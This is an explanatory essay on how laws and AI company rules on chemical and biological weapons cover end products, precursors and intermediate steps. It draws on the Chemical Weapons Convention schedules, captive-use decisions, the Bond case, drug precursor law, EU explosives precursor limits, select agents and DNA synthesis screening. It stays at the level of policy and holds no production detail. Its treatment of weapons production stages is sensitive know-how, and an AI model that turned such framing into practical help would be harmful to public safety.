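# What AI rules on chemical and biological weapons cover: end products, precursors and intermediate steps

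## The production chain and the question of where a rule should stop

A chemical weapon harms people through a chemical's toxicity. A biological weapon uses a pathogen, such as a bacterium or virus, or a toxin, which is a poison that a living organism produces. Treaties ban both, and national laws control many of the materials that go into them. More recently, companies that build AI models have written their own rules about what the models may help with, and a few legislatures have begun to impose duties on these companies.

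To carry out a chemical or biological attack, someone has to form the idea, get materials, make or grow the agent, put it into a form that will spread, and release it. Most of these steps also occur in work that no government wants to stop. Vaccine makers grow pathogens, farmers spray toxic chemicals, and drug companies make and purify poisonous compounds. So a rule against helping with chemical and biological weapons has to stop somewhere between the finished weapon and basic chemistry teaching, and the people who write such rules have chosen very different stopping points.

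### The chain

Researchers have divided the production chain for biological weapons into stages in several ways. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment on whether GPT-4, then the company's leading model, helped people find dangerous information. The experiment divided the chain into five stages: ideation (deciding what to attempt), acquisition (getting the starting material), magnification (making more of it), formulation (preparing it for use) and release.

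An earlier version, which Sandberg and Nelson published in 2020 and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises, begins with the actor's intention and divides the middle differently. The intention becomes a biological idea, the idea becomes data, such as the genome of a pathogen, and the data become a living thing, which the actor cultures and tests before dispersing it. A law that controls only materials does not cover the data stage, when the genome is still information in a computer file.

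Both chains are biological. Chemical weapons follow much the same sequence, with chemical reactions where biology has growth.

One reason to map the production chain is to find places to intervene, according to *Report launch*, in which Nelson and Rose announce their study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reproduce the study's diagram of the chain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The diagram marks the tasks that a general-purpose AI system could help with and those that a specialised biological tool could help with. Several separate tasks are marked, which suggests that a rule covering only the final step would leave out much of what AI could help with.

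How much such a rule would leave out depends on how the steps combine. In OpenAI's experiment, participants who missed a preliminary step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same category, because failing a basic step would have prevented success at later ones. When steps are independent, their chances of success multiply. As an invented example, suppose a plan has ten independent steps and the actor has a 50% chance at each. The plan succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If outside help raises the chance to 90% on three of the steps, the plan succeeds about once in 176 attempts, nearly six times as often, even though no single piece of help looked decisive.

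Sandberg and Nelson made this argument more formally. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), they assumed that biological events and actors follow a power law, with very many small ones and a few enormous ones, and showed that making several steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. The paper also cites an opposing view that a biological AI tool adds meaningfully to real-world risk only if it changes the chain on its own.

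This disagreement affects where a rule should stop. If only decisive help counts, a rule can concentrate on a few critical steps. If small gains compound, help with ordinary intermediate steps counts too, and the case for covering earlier steps is stronger. But multiplying the chances of success at each step also supports the narrower rule, because a single step the actor cannot do at all keeps the overall chance at zero, however easy the others become. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite make a weaker claim. They argue that acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures still pose significant challenges for novices, but a step that is merely hard lowers the overall chance without bringing it to zero. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) also calls physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a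 barrier, though not an absolute one. The assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful, since a person who fails at one laboratory procedure will probably fail at the next.

### What the terms mean

The *end product* is the finished toxic chemical, pathogen or toxin, or the weapon that contains it. A *precursor* is a chemical that reacts at some stage in making another. This definition follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers any reactant that takes part "at any stage in the production by whatever method" of a toxic chemical (text on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, OPCW). Legal lists name some precursors but leave out many others.

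An *intermediate step* is any stage before the end product, such as obtaining a material, making an intermediate compound, assembling a gene or solving a laboratory problem. The term is broader than "precursor". Purifying a compound, for example, is an intermediate step that doesn't turn one chemical into another, so a rule that mentions only precursors may well miss it. Biology has no exact counterpart to the precursor, but the closest is a stretch of genetic material that could go into a complete organism.

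*Dual-use* means usable for both legitimate and harmful ends. Chemists first encountered the term as a label for substances and equipment, but it also applies to knowledge. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, observes in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information needed to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. For AI models, the term also covers general abilities. OpenAI says that the abilities to reason over biological data, predict chemical reactions and guide laboratory experiments drive drug discovery, but could also help a person with little expertise recreate a biological threat. Steps in the middle of the production chain are therefore normally dual-use, and a rule that treated this as a warning sign would constantly flag legitimate work.

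*Uplift* is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines uplift by looking at how AI might make parts of the known route to a biological weapon easier or more accessible, because its authors knew of no credible claim that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes.

Whether an AI system gives uplift depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet, and included the time they took among its measures, so faster work alone would have counted. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about one of the company's most capable models, explains significant uplift as "capabilities they could not find anywhere else", which is a stricter test. An AI system that gathers scattered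 public facts in an hour, when a novice would have needed a month, gives uplift in OpenAI's sense and arguably none in Anthropic's. The difference matters in practice, since Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose systems let novices find relevant information and put it into context faster than internet searches alone do.

### Four sample requests

Four requests to an AI model, all of them abstract, make it possible to compare rules that use quite different vocabularies:

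1. Help with an end product.
2. Help with a listed precursor or a listed gene sequence.
3. Help with an unlisted intermediate compound, or a technique, that has legitimate uses.
4. General textbook knowledge.

The order runs roughly from the end of the chain back to its beginning, but the line between the listed precursor and the unlisted intermediate is a legal one. Both may be equally close to the end product and differ only in that a committee put one of them on a list. Textbook knowledge is the hardest of the four to restrict and the easiest to justify sharing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that basic scientific concepts and techniques are widely available to beginners because they are foundational, but that people could also misuse these concepts. It adds that producing a biological agent is a long process that takes laboratory experience as well as information.

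The four requests deliberately leave out the user's purpose, because that is what an AI company can see least well in real use. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could type the same sentence, even one about the end product, since the researcher may need the live pathogen. Asking users for their purpose does not settle the matter because, according to Anthropic, sophisticated actors who mean harm know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A rule that depends on purpose therefore needs evidence from outside the request, such as the user's identity, the quantities involved or what the user does afterwards.

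### Four kinds of rule

**Laws on materials** bind the people and firms that make, hold, sell or move a substance or an organism. Some of these laws implement treaties, which bind the states themselves. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that member states must ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are used only for permitted purposes. An AI model that explains a reaction has not handled any material, so the explanation does not trigger these laws. If a user then runs the reaction, the law applies to that user just as it would if the explanation had come from a library book.

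**Laws on instructions** apply to anyone who teaches or passes on know-how, and may also set a condition about what the speaker knew or intended. These laws look closest to what an AI model does, but they fit it least well. When a model writes the instructions, the speaker might be the company, the user who prompted it, or legally nobody, and a condition about intent is hard to apply to software.

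**Duties on AI developers** apply to the companies that build AI models, usually only those that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. These duties often depend on a property of the model, such as the computing power used to train it, regardless of what users request. The developer may have to test for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report incidents, and it can break the law by skipping a required test even if nobody ever misuses the model. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management by AI developers as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legal requirements.

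Companies' usage policies and filters often appear together, but they work differently. A usage policy sets terms for how customers may use a product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. Its weapons clause covers finished biological and chemical weapons as well as their precursors and delivery mechanisms, and a user who breaches it can lose access. A filter is software that responds to the content of the text and places no obligations on users. It is commonly a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. A flag may lead to a refusal or to a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead.

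A filter screens text and a policy governs conduct, so a blocked request is not always a violation. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself mean the user has violated its policy. A toxicologist who sends the request for an unlisted intermediate may comply with the law and the company's terms and still get no answer. A user with harmful aims may also break the policy by requesting textbook knowledge that no sensible filter would stop. OpenAI also trains the model itself to answer dual-use requests from the general public with high-level explanation and to withhold the detail a novice would need. Monitors block answers that look unsafe, and reviewers can suspend accounts or, in egregious cases, notify the police.

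### Covering too little and covering too much

A rule can cover too little of the production chain if it focuses on the finished weapon. Most people would define a chemical weapon as a bomb or shell with poison inside. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* accepts that description as correct but notes that a definition based on it would cover only a small portion of what the convention prohibits. Under the popular definition, somebody who kept the chemical in one building and the empty shells in another would own no chemical weapon, but the convention counts each component separately. An AI rule based on the popular definition would leave an even larger gap, because most of what a person might want from an AI model concerns work done before a weapon exists.

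The opposite error is to restrict steps so early in the chain that the rule blocks medical work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which it says scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure in humans crash. A rule against helping to isolate toxins would have applied to them, and the chemistry at that stage would not have distinguished them from poisoners. Live vaccines show the problem even more plainly, because their makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent.

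Anthropic has an interest in such examples because they help explain why its filters block legitimate users, but the examples are valid whether or not it offers them in good faith. The Irish Times reports a related remark by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that staff at pharmaceutical companies handle dangerous biological material all the time and have protocols for it. The institution around their work separates it from an attacker's, but a chat request reveals almost nothing about that institution.

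A filter produces a false negative when it misses restricted content and a false positive when it flags content outside the restricted category. Both errors are defined by the written rule, which may itself be wrong. If the rule restricts all work with toxins, a filter that blocks the captopril chemist is applying it correctly. Better engineering can reduce false positives, but only a change in the rule would let that chemist through.

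Blocking too little and blocking too much also do different amounts of harm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that frustrating users was the lesser harm. This reasoning is strong if blocked users lose only convenience, but it is weaker the more of them work on vaccines and antidotes, because a broad rule then also hinders defences against the weapons it is meant to prevent.

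## Chemical weapons, drug and explosives law: precursor lists and the purpose test

Governments had to weigh the same two errors for chemicals long before AI filters existed. Most chemicals that could be used to make chemical weapons are also used to make pesticides, plastics or medicines, so banning them would have closed ordinary factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans a purpose instead. Its lists of chemicals mainly determine what companies must declare and what inspectors may visit. Drug and explosives laws rely much more on lists.

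### Weapons by default

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Chlorine at a waterworks and pesticide in a farmer's shed are both toxic chemicals under this definition.

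The waterworks stays lawful because the article, which the OPCW publishes, lists permitted purposes. These are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities, as well as protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, and law enforcement, including riot control. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It is a purpose test because the same drum of a chemical is lawful or unlawful depending on what its holder intends to do with it.

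The clause on types and quantities matters because intentions are hard to prove and stocks are fairly easy to count. A pest-control firm can easily explain a few drums of a toxic pesticide. If it has a thousand drums and no customers, that explanation fails, and the drums are chemical weapons even if nobody finds a plan to use them.

The same rule covers precursors, however many reactions separate them from the weapon. The definition of a precursor excludes equipment and know-how because they are not reactants, but a state that uses them to develop or produce a chemical weapon still violates Article I.

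The definition of a precursor expressly includes the *key component* of a binary or multicomponent system. A binary weapon keeps two chemicals apart until shortly before use, when they mix and form the poison. The key component is the precursor that most determines the final product's toxicity and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals. If the rule covered only finished poisons, a state with a full arsenal of binary shells could claim that it had no chemical weapons.

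The convention has one rule that covers only the end of the production chain, and it applies to factories. A *chemical weapons production facility* is equipment, or the building around it, for the "final technological stage" of production, where the material flowing through the plant would contain a chemical from the strictest of the convention's lists, or another chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no lawful use above one tonne a year. Plants that fill munitions also count. Plants that handle earlier stages generally do not, however much of a precursor they make. States must destroy these facilities or get permission to convert them, and a rule covering every stage would have applied that requirement to a good part of the chemical industry. This is probably why the drafters defined factories more narrowly than chemicals.

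### The three schedules

Inspectors can't tell from a purpose test where to look, because toxic chemicals and their precursors are used throughout industry. The convention therefore lists chemicals in three schedules. Makers of these chemicals must report to their governments, which pass the declarations on to the OPCW.

The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the schedules. Member states repeated this in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), stressing that the prohibitions "are not limited to chemicals specifically listed". An unlisted chemical that someone makes to poison people is a chemical weapon, but routine declarations are unlikely to reveal it.

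The criteria for listing a chemical include whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon, how toxic it is, how much lawful use it has and, for precursors, how close it is to a finished agent. OPCW (2019) reprints them in a guide to the schedules. Two decisions of the member states give the amounts that trigger a declaration: OPCW's *Understanding of the Concept of “Captive Use”* (2004) for Schedules 2 and 3, and OPCW's *Understanding Relating to the Concept of “Captive Use”* (2005) for Schedule 1. The table adds the convention's thresholds for unlisted organic chemicals.

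| | Precursors that qualify | Lawful use | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Those for the final single stage of making a Schedule 1 agent | Little or none | More than 100 g for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, with a ceiling of 10 kg per facility |
| Schedule 2 | Those that react in the final stage, or are important to production in another way | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
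| Schedule 3 | Those that are important to production | Often large-scale | More than 30 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | No criterion | Ordinary | More than 200 tonnes per site, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The Schedule 3 threshold is 300,000 times the Schedule 1 threshold. All three schedules contain both toxic chemicals and precursors. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, sums up Schedule 2 as precursors and Schedule 3 as dual-use chemicals, which is handy but not quite accurate.

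The thresholds also apply to different activities. Under Schedule 2, a site must declare what it produces, processes or consumes, and processing includes purification. Schedule 3 declarations cover only production, so a firm that buys and purifies a thousand tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical does not have to declare it under that schedule.

Crossing a threshold requires paperwork and may lead to an inspection, but it does not make the activity illegal. A company can lawfully produce thousands of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are stricter. States may keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no state may hold more than one tonne of them in total. The convention still allows a laboratory to use a small amount of a nerve agent to test an antidote.

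Lists also lag behind events. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of the Novichok family, which no schedule then covered. Member states agreed to amend Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives February 2021 as the date the change took effect for Canada. The purpose test already applied to the Salisbury agent, but the amendment added the duty to declare such chemicals and the limits on holding them.

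### When an intermediate counts as produced

Chemical plants often make a substance and use it up moments later, inside the same pipework, to make something else. Nobody at the plant sells or sees the substance. Officials call this *captive use*, and it raises the question of whether the plant has "produced" the substance. This is the closest existing law comes to addressing whether an intermediate step counts in its own right.

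According to the OPCW, its member states agreed in 2004 that production of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals includes intermediates, by-products and waste products that a plant makes and consumes within a defined manufacturing sequence, if they are chemically stable and last long enough to be isolated. They count even if nobody isolates them in normal operation, and regardless of what the plant's owner wants from the process. Member states adopted nearly identical wording for Schedule 1 a year later.

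The member states said they were worried about uneven treatment. Suppose two plants each make 50 tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical, but one stores it in a tank before using it and the other pipes it straight into the next reaction. Without the decision, the first plant might have declared its 50 tonnes and the second nothing, although either could divert the chemical with some replumbing.

Rules on intermediates need a lower limit, because many reactions pass through states too brief to capture. US regulations set one for Schedule 1 chemicals, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Production of Intermediate Schedule 1 Chemicals* (2012) explains to American manufacturers. Firms must declare an intermediate once their yearly Schedule 1 production passes 100 grams, unless it is a *transient intermediate*, which exists so briefly that nobody could isolate it even by dismantling the plant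 or stopping the process. The bureau adds that a process with a transient Schedule 1 intermediate will probably require a declaration anyway, because of other chemicals in it.

For Schedule 1, all this was precautionary. The OPCW's scientific advisers told member states in 2005 that they knew of no current example, and the American bureau knew of none in 2012, though it noted that the scientific literature describes such processes. The states also saw that if intermediates count towards the 10 kg ceiling, a future drug process could reach it without anyone holding the chemical. So the OPCW, in its decision, asked its Executive Council to deal promptly with any request to raise the limit for a particular chemical.

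These decisions settle only what a plant must declare, and only for scheduled intermediates, but their reasoning is useful for AI. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a route to a legitimate medicine, and the route passes through a listed chemical that a person could isolate. By the logic of captive use, the answer includes help with the listed chemical, whatever the chemist is trying to make. A step that yields nothing a person could isolate would not count separately. An AI rule could likewise ask whether a user who stopped at a given step would already have something dangerous. However, the case for counting intermediates is weaker when the result is a refusal, because the chemist then gets no answer, whereas a company that must declare a chemical only has to complete some paperwork.

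### The American statute and the *Bond* case

Each member state has to write the convention's ban into its own criminal law. The United States did so in 1998 with section 229 of its federal criminal code. The definitions in *Chemical Weapons* (United States Code, 2011) follow Article II almost word for word, including the coverage of precursors that take part at any stage of production. A person who knowingly develops, acquires, possesses or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for any term of years, and if someone dies the penalty is life imprisonment or death. Knowingly assisting someone else is also a crime. Congress added a separate exemption for pepper spray and similar self-defence devices, presumably because the broad definition left their status in doubt.

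The prosecution of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, tested how broad the federal chemical weapons law was. In 2006 Bond learned that her husband had fathered her closest friend's unborn child. She stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online, and over the following months went to the friend's home at least 24 times to spread them on the car door, the mailbox and the doorknob. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, but Bond wanted to cause a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and the friend avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and chemical weapons offences. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), she pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon but kept her right to appeal.

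Read literally, the law covered the chemicals in *Bond v. United States* as chemical weapons. They were toxic chemicals because they could cause death or permanent harm, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. The US Supreme Court nevertheless threw out the conviction in 2014.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied mainly on the division of power between the federal government and the states. Ordinary assaults are a matter for the states, and the Court will not read a federal law as taking them over unless Congress has made that clear. Roberts found that the definition did not make it clear. Read literally, it would make a federal criminal of a parent who considers poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar. The government replied that Bond had used specialised, highly toxic chemicals, so the Court did not need to decide about household products. Roberts answered that the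 government's reading would still cover household products. He also argued that nobody would ordinarily call what Bond did chemical warfare, and pointed out that Pennsylvania already had laws against assault.

The Court doubted that the convention covers conduct like Bond's but declined to interpret the convention. Roberts accepted that the same two chemicals might be chemical weapons if someone used them to poison a city's water supply.

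Three justices agreed that Bond should win but rejected this reading of the statute. Justice Scalia argued that ordinary usage is irrelevant when a law supplies its own definition, and that the majority had worked backwards from consequences it disliked. The ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes his summary of the new principle, that whatever has broad, serious and apparently unnecessary consequences "is ambiguous!" He would have held that the statute covered Bond's conduct but that Congress had no power to make it do so. He also complained that the Court had replaced a broad rule with one nobody could apply, since whether a chemical is a weapon now depends on both the substance and the circumstances. He asked what would happen to someone who put household detergent in a neighbourhood water fountain.

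That complaint is especially strong against a rule that software must apply, because a judge can hear evidence about one case, while the designer of a filter has to decide millions in advance. But Roberts was also right that a definition based on purpose alone covers trivial cases, and AI bills that borrow the word "weapon" raise the same dispute. *Bond* changed very little about how the law treats the production chain. The Court narrowed the statute where the harm is small and local but left the words "at any stage" alone, so the decision would not help someone who collects early precursors for a mass poisoning.

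### How drug law follows the chain backwards

Lawmakers who ban a drug face much the same problem, because a person who cannot buy the drug may be able to buy its ingredients. The US Controlled Substances Act has different rules for substances depending on how close they are to the finished drug.

The *immediate precursor* is the category closest to the controlled drug. The government formally designates a substance as an immediate precursor because it is the main compound for making the drug, is an immediate chemical step towards it, and needs control to limit the drug's manufacture. The government may then put the precursor in the same schedule as the drug without showing that anyone abuses the precursor itself. But the Act doesn't allow any other substance to be scheduled solely because it is a precursor of the immediate precursor.

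For chemicals further back in production, American drug law combines a purpose test with separate lists that carry lighter duties. A company that trades in a *listed chemical* has to keep records and report suspicious orders. Possessing one is not generally a crime, but it becomes a serious one if the holder intends to make a controlled drug illegally. Selling one is a crime if the seller knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the buyer will use it for that purpose.

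Congress added the *analogue* rule in 1986 because chemists were altering banned drugs slightly to escape the schedules. Broadly, if a new substance closely resembles a drug from the two strictest schedules in its structure and in its actual or claimed effect, and someone means it for human consumption, the law treats it as a banned drug. The rule therefore covers some substances that are not on any list. It also brings back Scalia's problem, because people can argue at length about whether two molecules are "substantially similar". The Supreme Court reduced the unfairness in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) by requiring proof that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

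The analogue rule covers only finished drugs that resemble other finished drugs, so it misses unlisted precursors that have no effect of their own on the nervous system. Traffickers have repeatedly switched to such precursors once the authorities listed the old ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this gap by covering every precursor from the start, but the drawback is that whether a precursor is prohibited depends entirely on its intended purpose.

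### Concentration limits and suspicious purchases

European Union law restricts sales of explosives precursors according to who the buyer is and how concentrated the product is. Under a 2019 regulation that has applied since February 2021, members of the public may not buy certain chemicals above a set concentration. They can buy hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach and disinfectant, at up to 12% by weight. A member state may license individuals to buy it at up to 35%, and businesses can buy stronger solutions if they need them for their trade.

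A concentration limit restricts a substance without banning it, on the assumption that a weak solution serves most honest users and is much less useful to a bomb-maker. OpenAI relies on a similar assumption about information when it gives the general public a high-level explanation but withholds detail. The assumption is safer for chemicals because anyone can measure their strength, whereas there is no agreed unit for how much detail an answer contains.

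The regulation also requires sellers to report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. This duty covers a second list of chemicals that the public may buy freely. A purchase may be suspicious if the customer seems unfamiliar with the intended use or cannot explain it plausibly, wants an unusual quantity or combination of products, refuses to show identification, or insists on paying in an unusual way. The seller needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion, not proof that the customer is planning an attack, and the police can then investigate.

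This suits the middle of the chain better than a flat ban because nearly all customers are innocent, and the law still treats them that way. But it works only if somebody can observe the customer. An AI company may see a user's questions over time and payment details, but usually not the delivery address or the size of the order.

### New chemicals and old lists

All these lists are weak against chemicals that do not exist yet. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, drew wide attention to this weakness in 2022. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how people might misuse its technology. As a thought experiment, the company used its medicine-design software to design poisons.

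Ekins reports in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the software took under six hours to produce 40,000 molecules that passed the team's chosen threshold. They included VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents of the twentieth century, and several other known chemical warfare agents. Many were new structures, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

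The experiment does not prove that AI can invent chemical weapons that no list covers, though people often cite it as proof. One reason is that the toxicity was itself a prediction. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* stresses that nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules, and says the hazard lies in how easily the team redirected the software.

The 40,000 figure is also not a count of unlisted chemicals. Some of the molecules were known agents, and several entries in Schedule 1 cover whole families of related structures, so a molecule can be new to science and already on the list. The claim that the precursors would also be unlisted is even harder to support, because a molecule's precursors depend on how someone makes it, and no one can check them against a schedule until a chemist has worked out a route.

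Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, went further and argued that such a molecule would almost certainly never threaten anyone. He wrote that no model could reliably judge whether a compound was feasible or affordable to make, and many promising drug candidates fail for that reason. He accepted that attackers would be interested in an agent they could make without any listed substance, but said the computational chemistry models of the time did not help with that. He was writing in April 2022 about specialised chemistry software, so his argument does not establish what later general-purpose systems can do.

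The two sides also disagreed about what should happen next. The company's researchers briefed the White House science office, and Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, told Scientific American in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work could be a springboard for policy. Von Csefalvay feared rules that would obstruct research without making anyone safer. Ekins himself later asked whether the work should have been done, and whether restrictions on AI might become part of a broader attack on science.

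The experiment changes little for criminal law, because anyone who made one of the new molecules to poison people would have a chemical weapon under Article II, whether or not the molecule was listed. Detection is weaker, because suppliers and inspectors watch for names on lists, and an order for the ingredients of an unknown agent might alert none of them. A filter that matched requests against the schedules could miss such an agent for the same reason.

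### The two tests and the four sample requests

None of these laws was written for questions to a chatbot, but each line they draw can be tried on the four requests.

A list test can quickly settle a request for help with an end product if the chemical is on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it doesn't cover new chemicals. A purpose test covers both, but it also allows some requests, because the convention permits a laboratory to make a small amount of a nerve agent to test protective equipment.

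A list test works best for listed precursors, but it also does the most damage there if a designer misreads it. A filter can recognise a chemical's name, but a place on Schedule 3 means that the chemical deserves monitoring, not that helping with it is wrong. Whole industries depend on some of these chemicals. If an AI company turned all three schedules into a list of forbidden topics, its rule would be far stricter than the treaty that contains them. This body of law does not cover listed gene sequences, although Schedule 1 includes two toxins that living organisms produce.

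The two tests can give opposite results for an unlisted intermediate. A list test allows the request, though very large producers must make declarations. Under the purpose test, the intermediate is a precursor, and therefore a chemical weapon, if the person who has it means to poison people with the product. The definition of a precursor doesn't cover techniques, such as a way of purifying something. For a request about a technique, the lawyer would have to ask whether the user was developing a weapon, or whether someone was knowingly helping to develop one.

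General textbook knowledge falls outside both the precursor lists and the purpose test, since a fact about chemistry is neither a listed substance nor a toxic chemical. A teacher who knowingly coached a poisoner with textbook facts could still be guilty of assisting, but that guilt would depend on what the teacher knew about the poisoner's plans.

The purpose test therefore works better for most of these requests, but an AI company rarely sees the stocks, purchases and behaviour that courts use to infer purpose. The closest workable model is probably that of European shopkeepers, who sell to almost everyone, ask what the product is for and report customers whose answers make no sense.

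## Biological law: listed organisms, gene fragments and risky research

A chemist who turns a precursor into a poison uses the precursor up, so the amount of starting material limits the amount of poison. Controls on precursors depend on this limit, because anyone who wants a lot of poison has to buy a lot of material, and sellers may notice. But organisms reproduce. A bacterium that divides once an hour has nearly 17 million descendants after a day, so the size of a purchase is a very poor guide to how much the buyer could grow.

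Genetic material also differs from a precursor because it is both information and a substance. DNA and RNA, known as *nucleic acids*, are chains of units called nucleotides, and the order of the units is the sequence. A laboratory can read a chain's sequence into a computer file, and a company can build a new chain from the file. Laws on materials apply to the chain but generally not to the file. A stretch of DNA can go into a complete genome much as a precursor goes into a poison, but cells can copy the DNA any number of times, and the same stretch may occur in both a pathogen and its harmless relatives.

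### A purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, used a purpose test two decades before the chemical treaty did. Under Article I, states may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" means preventing disease, for example by vaccination. The article also bans equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

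The treaty has no schedules, no definition of a biological agent and no mention of precursors. Its member states filled part of the gap at their 2011 review conference by confirming that Article I covers natural, altered and artificially created agents and toxins "as well as their components". A piece of a genome could be a component, but the purpose test applies to it too, so a vaccine laboratory may keep one.

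Quantities are much weaker evidence here than under the chemical treaty. A vaccine factory may have good reason to grow a pathogen in large tanks, while one vial is enough to start a culture for an attack. The convention also has no inspectorate like the OPCW to check quantities.

The United States applies the purpose test to individuals in section 175 of its federal criminal code. Anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, which prosecutors can use without proving a plan to hurt anyone. It carries up to ten years in prison and covers possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify.

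The code's definition of a biological agent includes any natural, engineered or synthesised component of a microorganism, if the component is capable of causing death, disease or certain kinds of damage. The word "capable" limits which precursors the definition covers. A complete genome that can start an infection probably qualifies, but a fragment that does nothing by itself probably does not. Someone who collected fragments for an attack could still be guilty of an attempt or a conspiracy, but prosecutors would have to prove that the person intended an attack.

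### When genetic material alone is on the list

The US *select agent* rules apply to a list of more than 60 pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register with the government, secure its premises and submit its staff to an FBI check. A scientist who keeps a listed pathogen without registering commits a crime, even if the research has a good purpose.

The rules cover genetic material on its own in two cases. The first is nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Some viral genomes can start an infection once inside a cell, whereas others cannot do so without proteins that the virus normally carries. The second is synthetic or recombinant nucleic acids that encode the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a cell or a laboratory system can make the toxin from them. The agencies exempt small amounts of the listed toxins and exclude certain weakened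 strains, some of which are used as vaccines.

In both situations, the test is what the material can already do. An isolated gene fragment from a listed virus usually fails it, so a laboratory can hold the fragment without registering. The chemical rules on captive use similarly count an intermediate only if somebody could isolate it.

For smallpox, Congress instead set a percentage threshold in a separate section of the criminal code, which bans unauthorised possession of the virus and of any derivative containing more than 85% of its gene sequence. The threshold is less precise than it looks, because the virus shares much of its genome with close relatives, including the virus in the smallpox vaccine. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the section, partly because scientists could not agree on which viruses it covered.

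### What a DNA supplier checks

Companies that make DNA to order turn a sequence file into physical material, so screening their orders is the closest biology has to a rule on an intermediate step. The supplier verifies who the customer is and uses software to compare the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms. A match, called a *sequence of concern*, leads to questions but does not automatically stop the sale. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, gives the aim as keeping such material from people "without a legitimate need". A supplier may therefore sell a sequence to one customer and refuse it to another.

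The 2024 framework was the first to make screening a condition of federal research money. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it defined a sequence of concern as one whose "best match", the known sequence it most resembled, belonged to a federally regulated agent. These agents were the organisms and toxins on the select agent list or, for international orders, on the Commerce Department's export control list.

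The definition excluded any sequence identical to one in an unregulated organism. Listed bacteria and their harmless relatives share many genes for basic cell functions, and a filter that flagged all of them would stop routine orders every day. The exclusion also makes biological sense, because a gene that is identical in both organisms is unlikely to explain why only one of them is dangerous. Suppliers could also exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk.

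A rule based on resemblance to listed organisms misses harmful sequences from unlisted ones. To address this, the framework's drafters planned to ask suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to try to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they came from. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) described the change as a shift from resemblance to function and noted, eleven days before the deadline, that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised.

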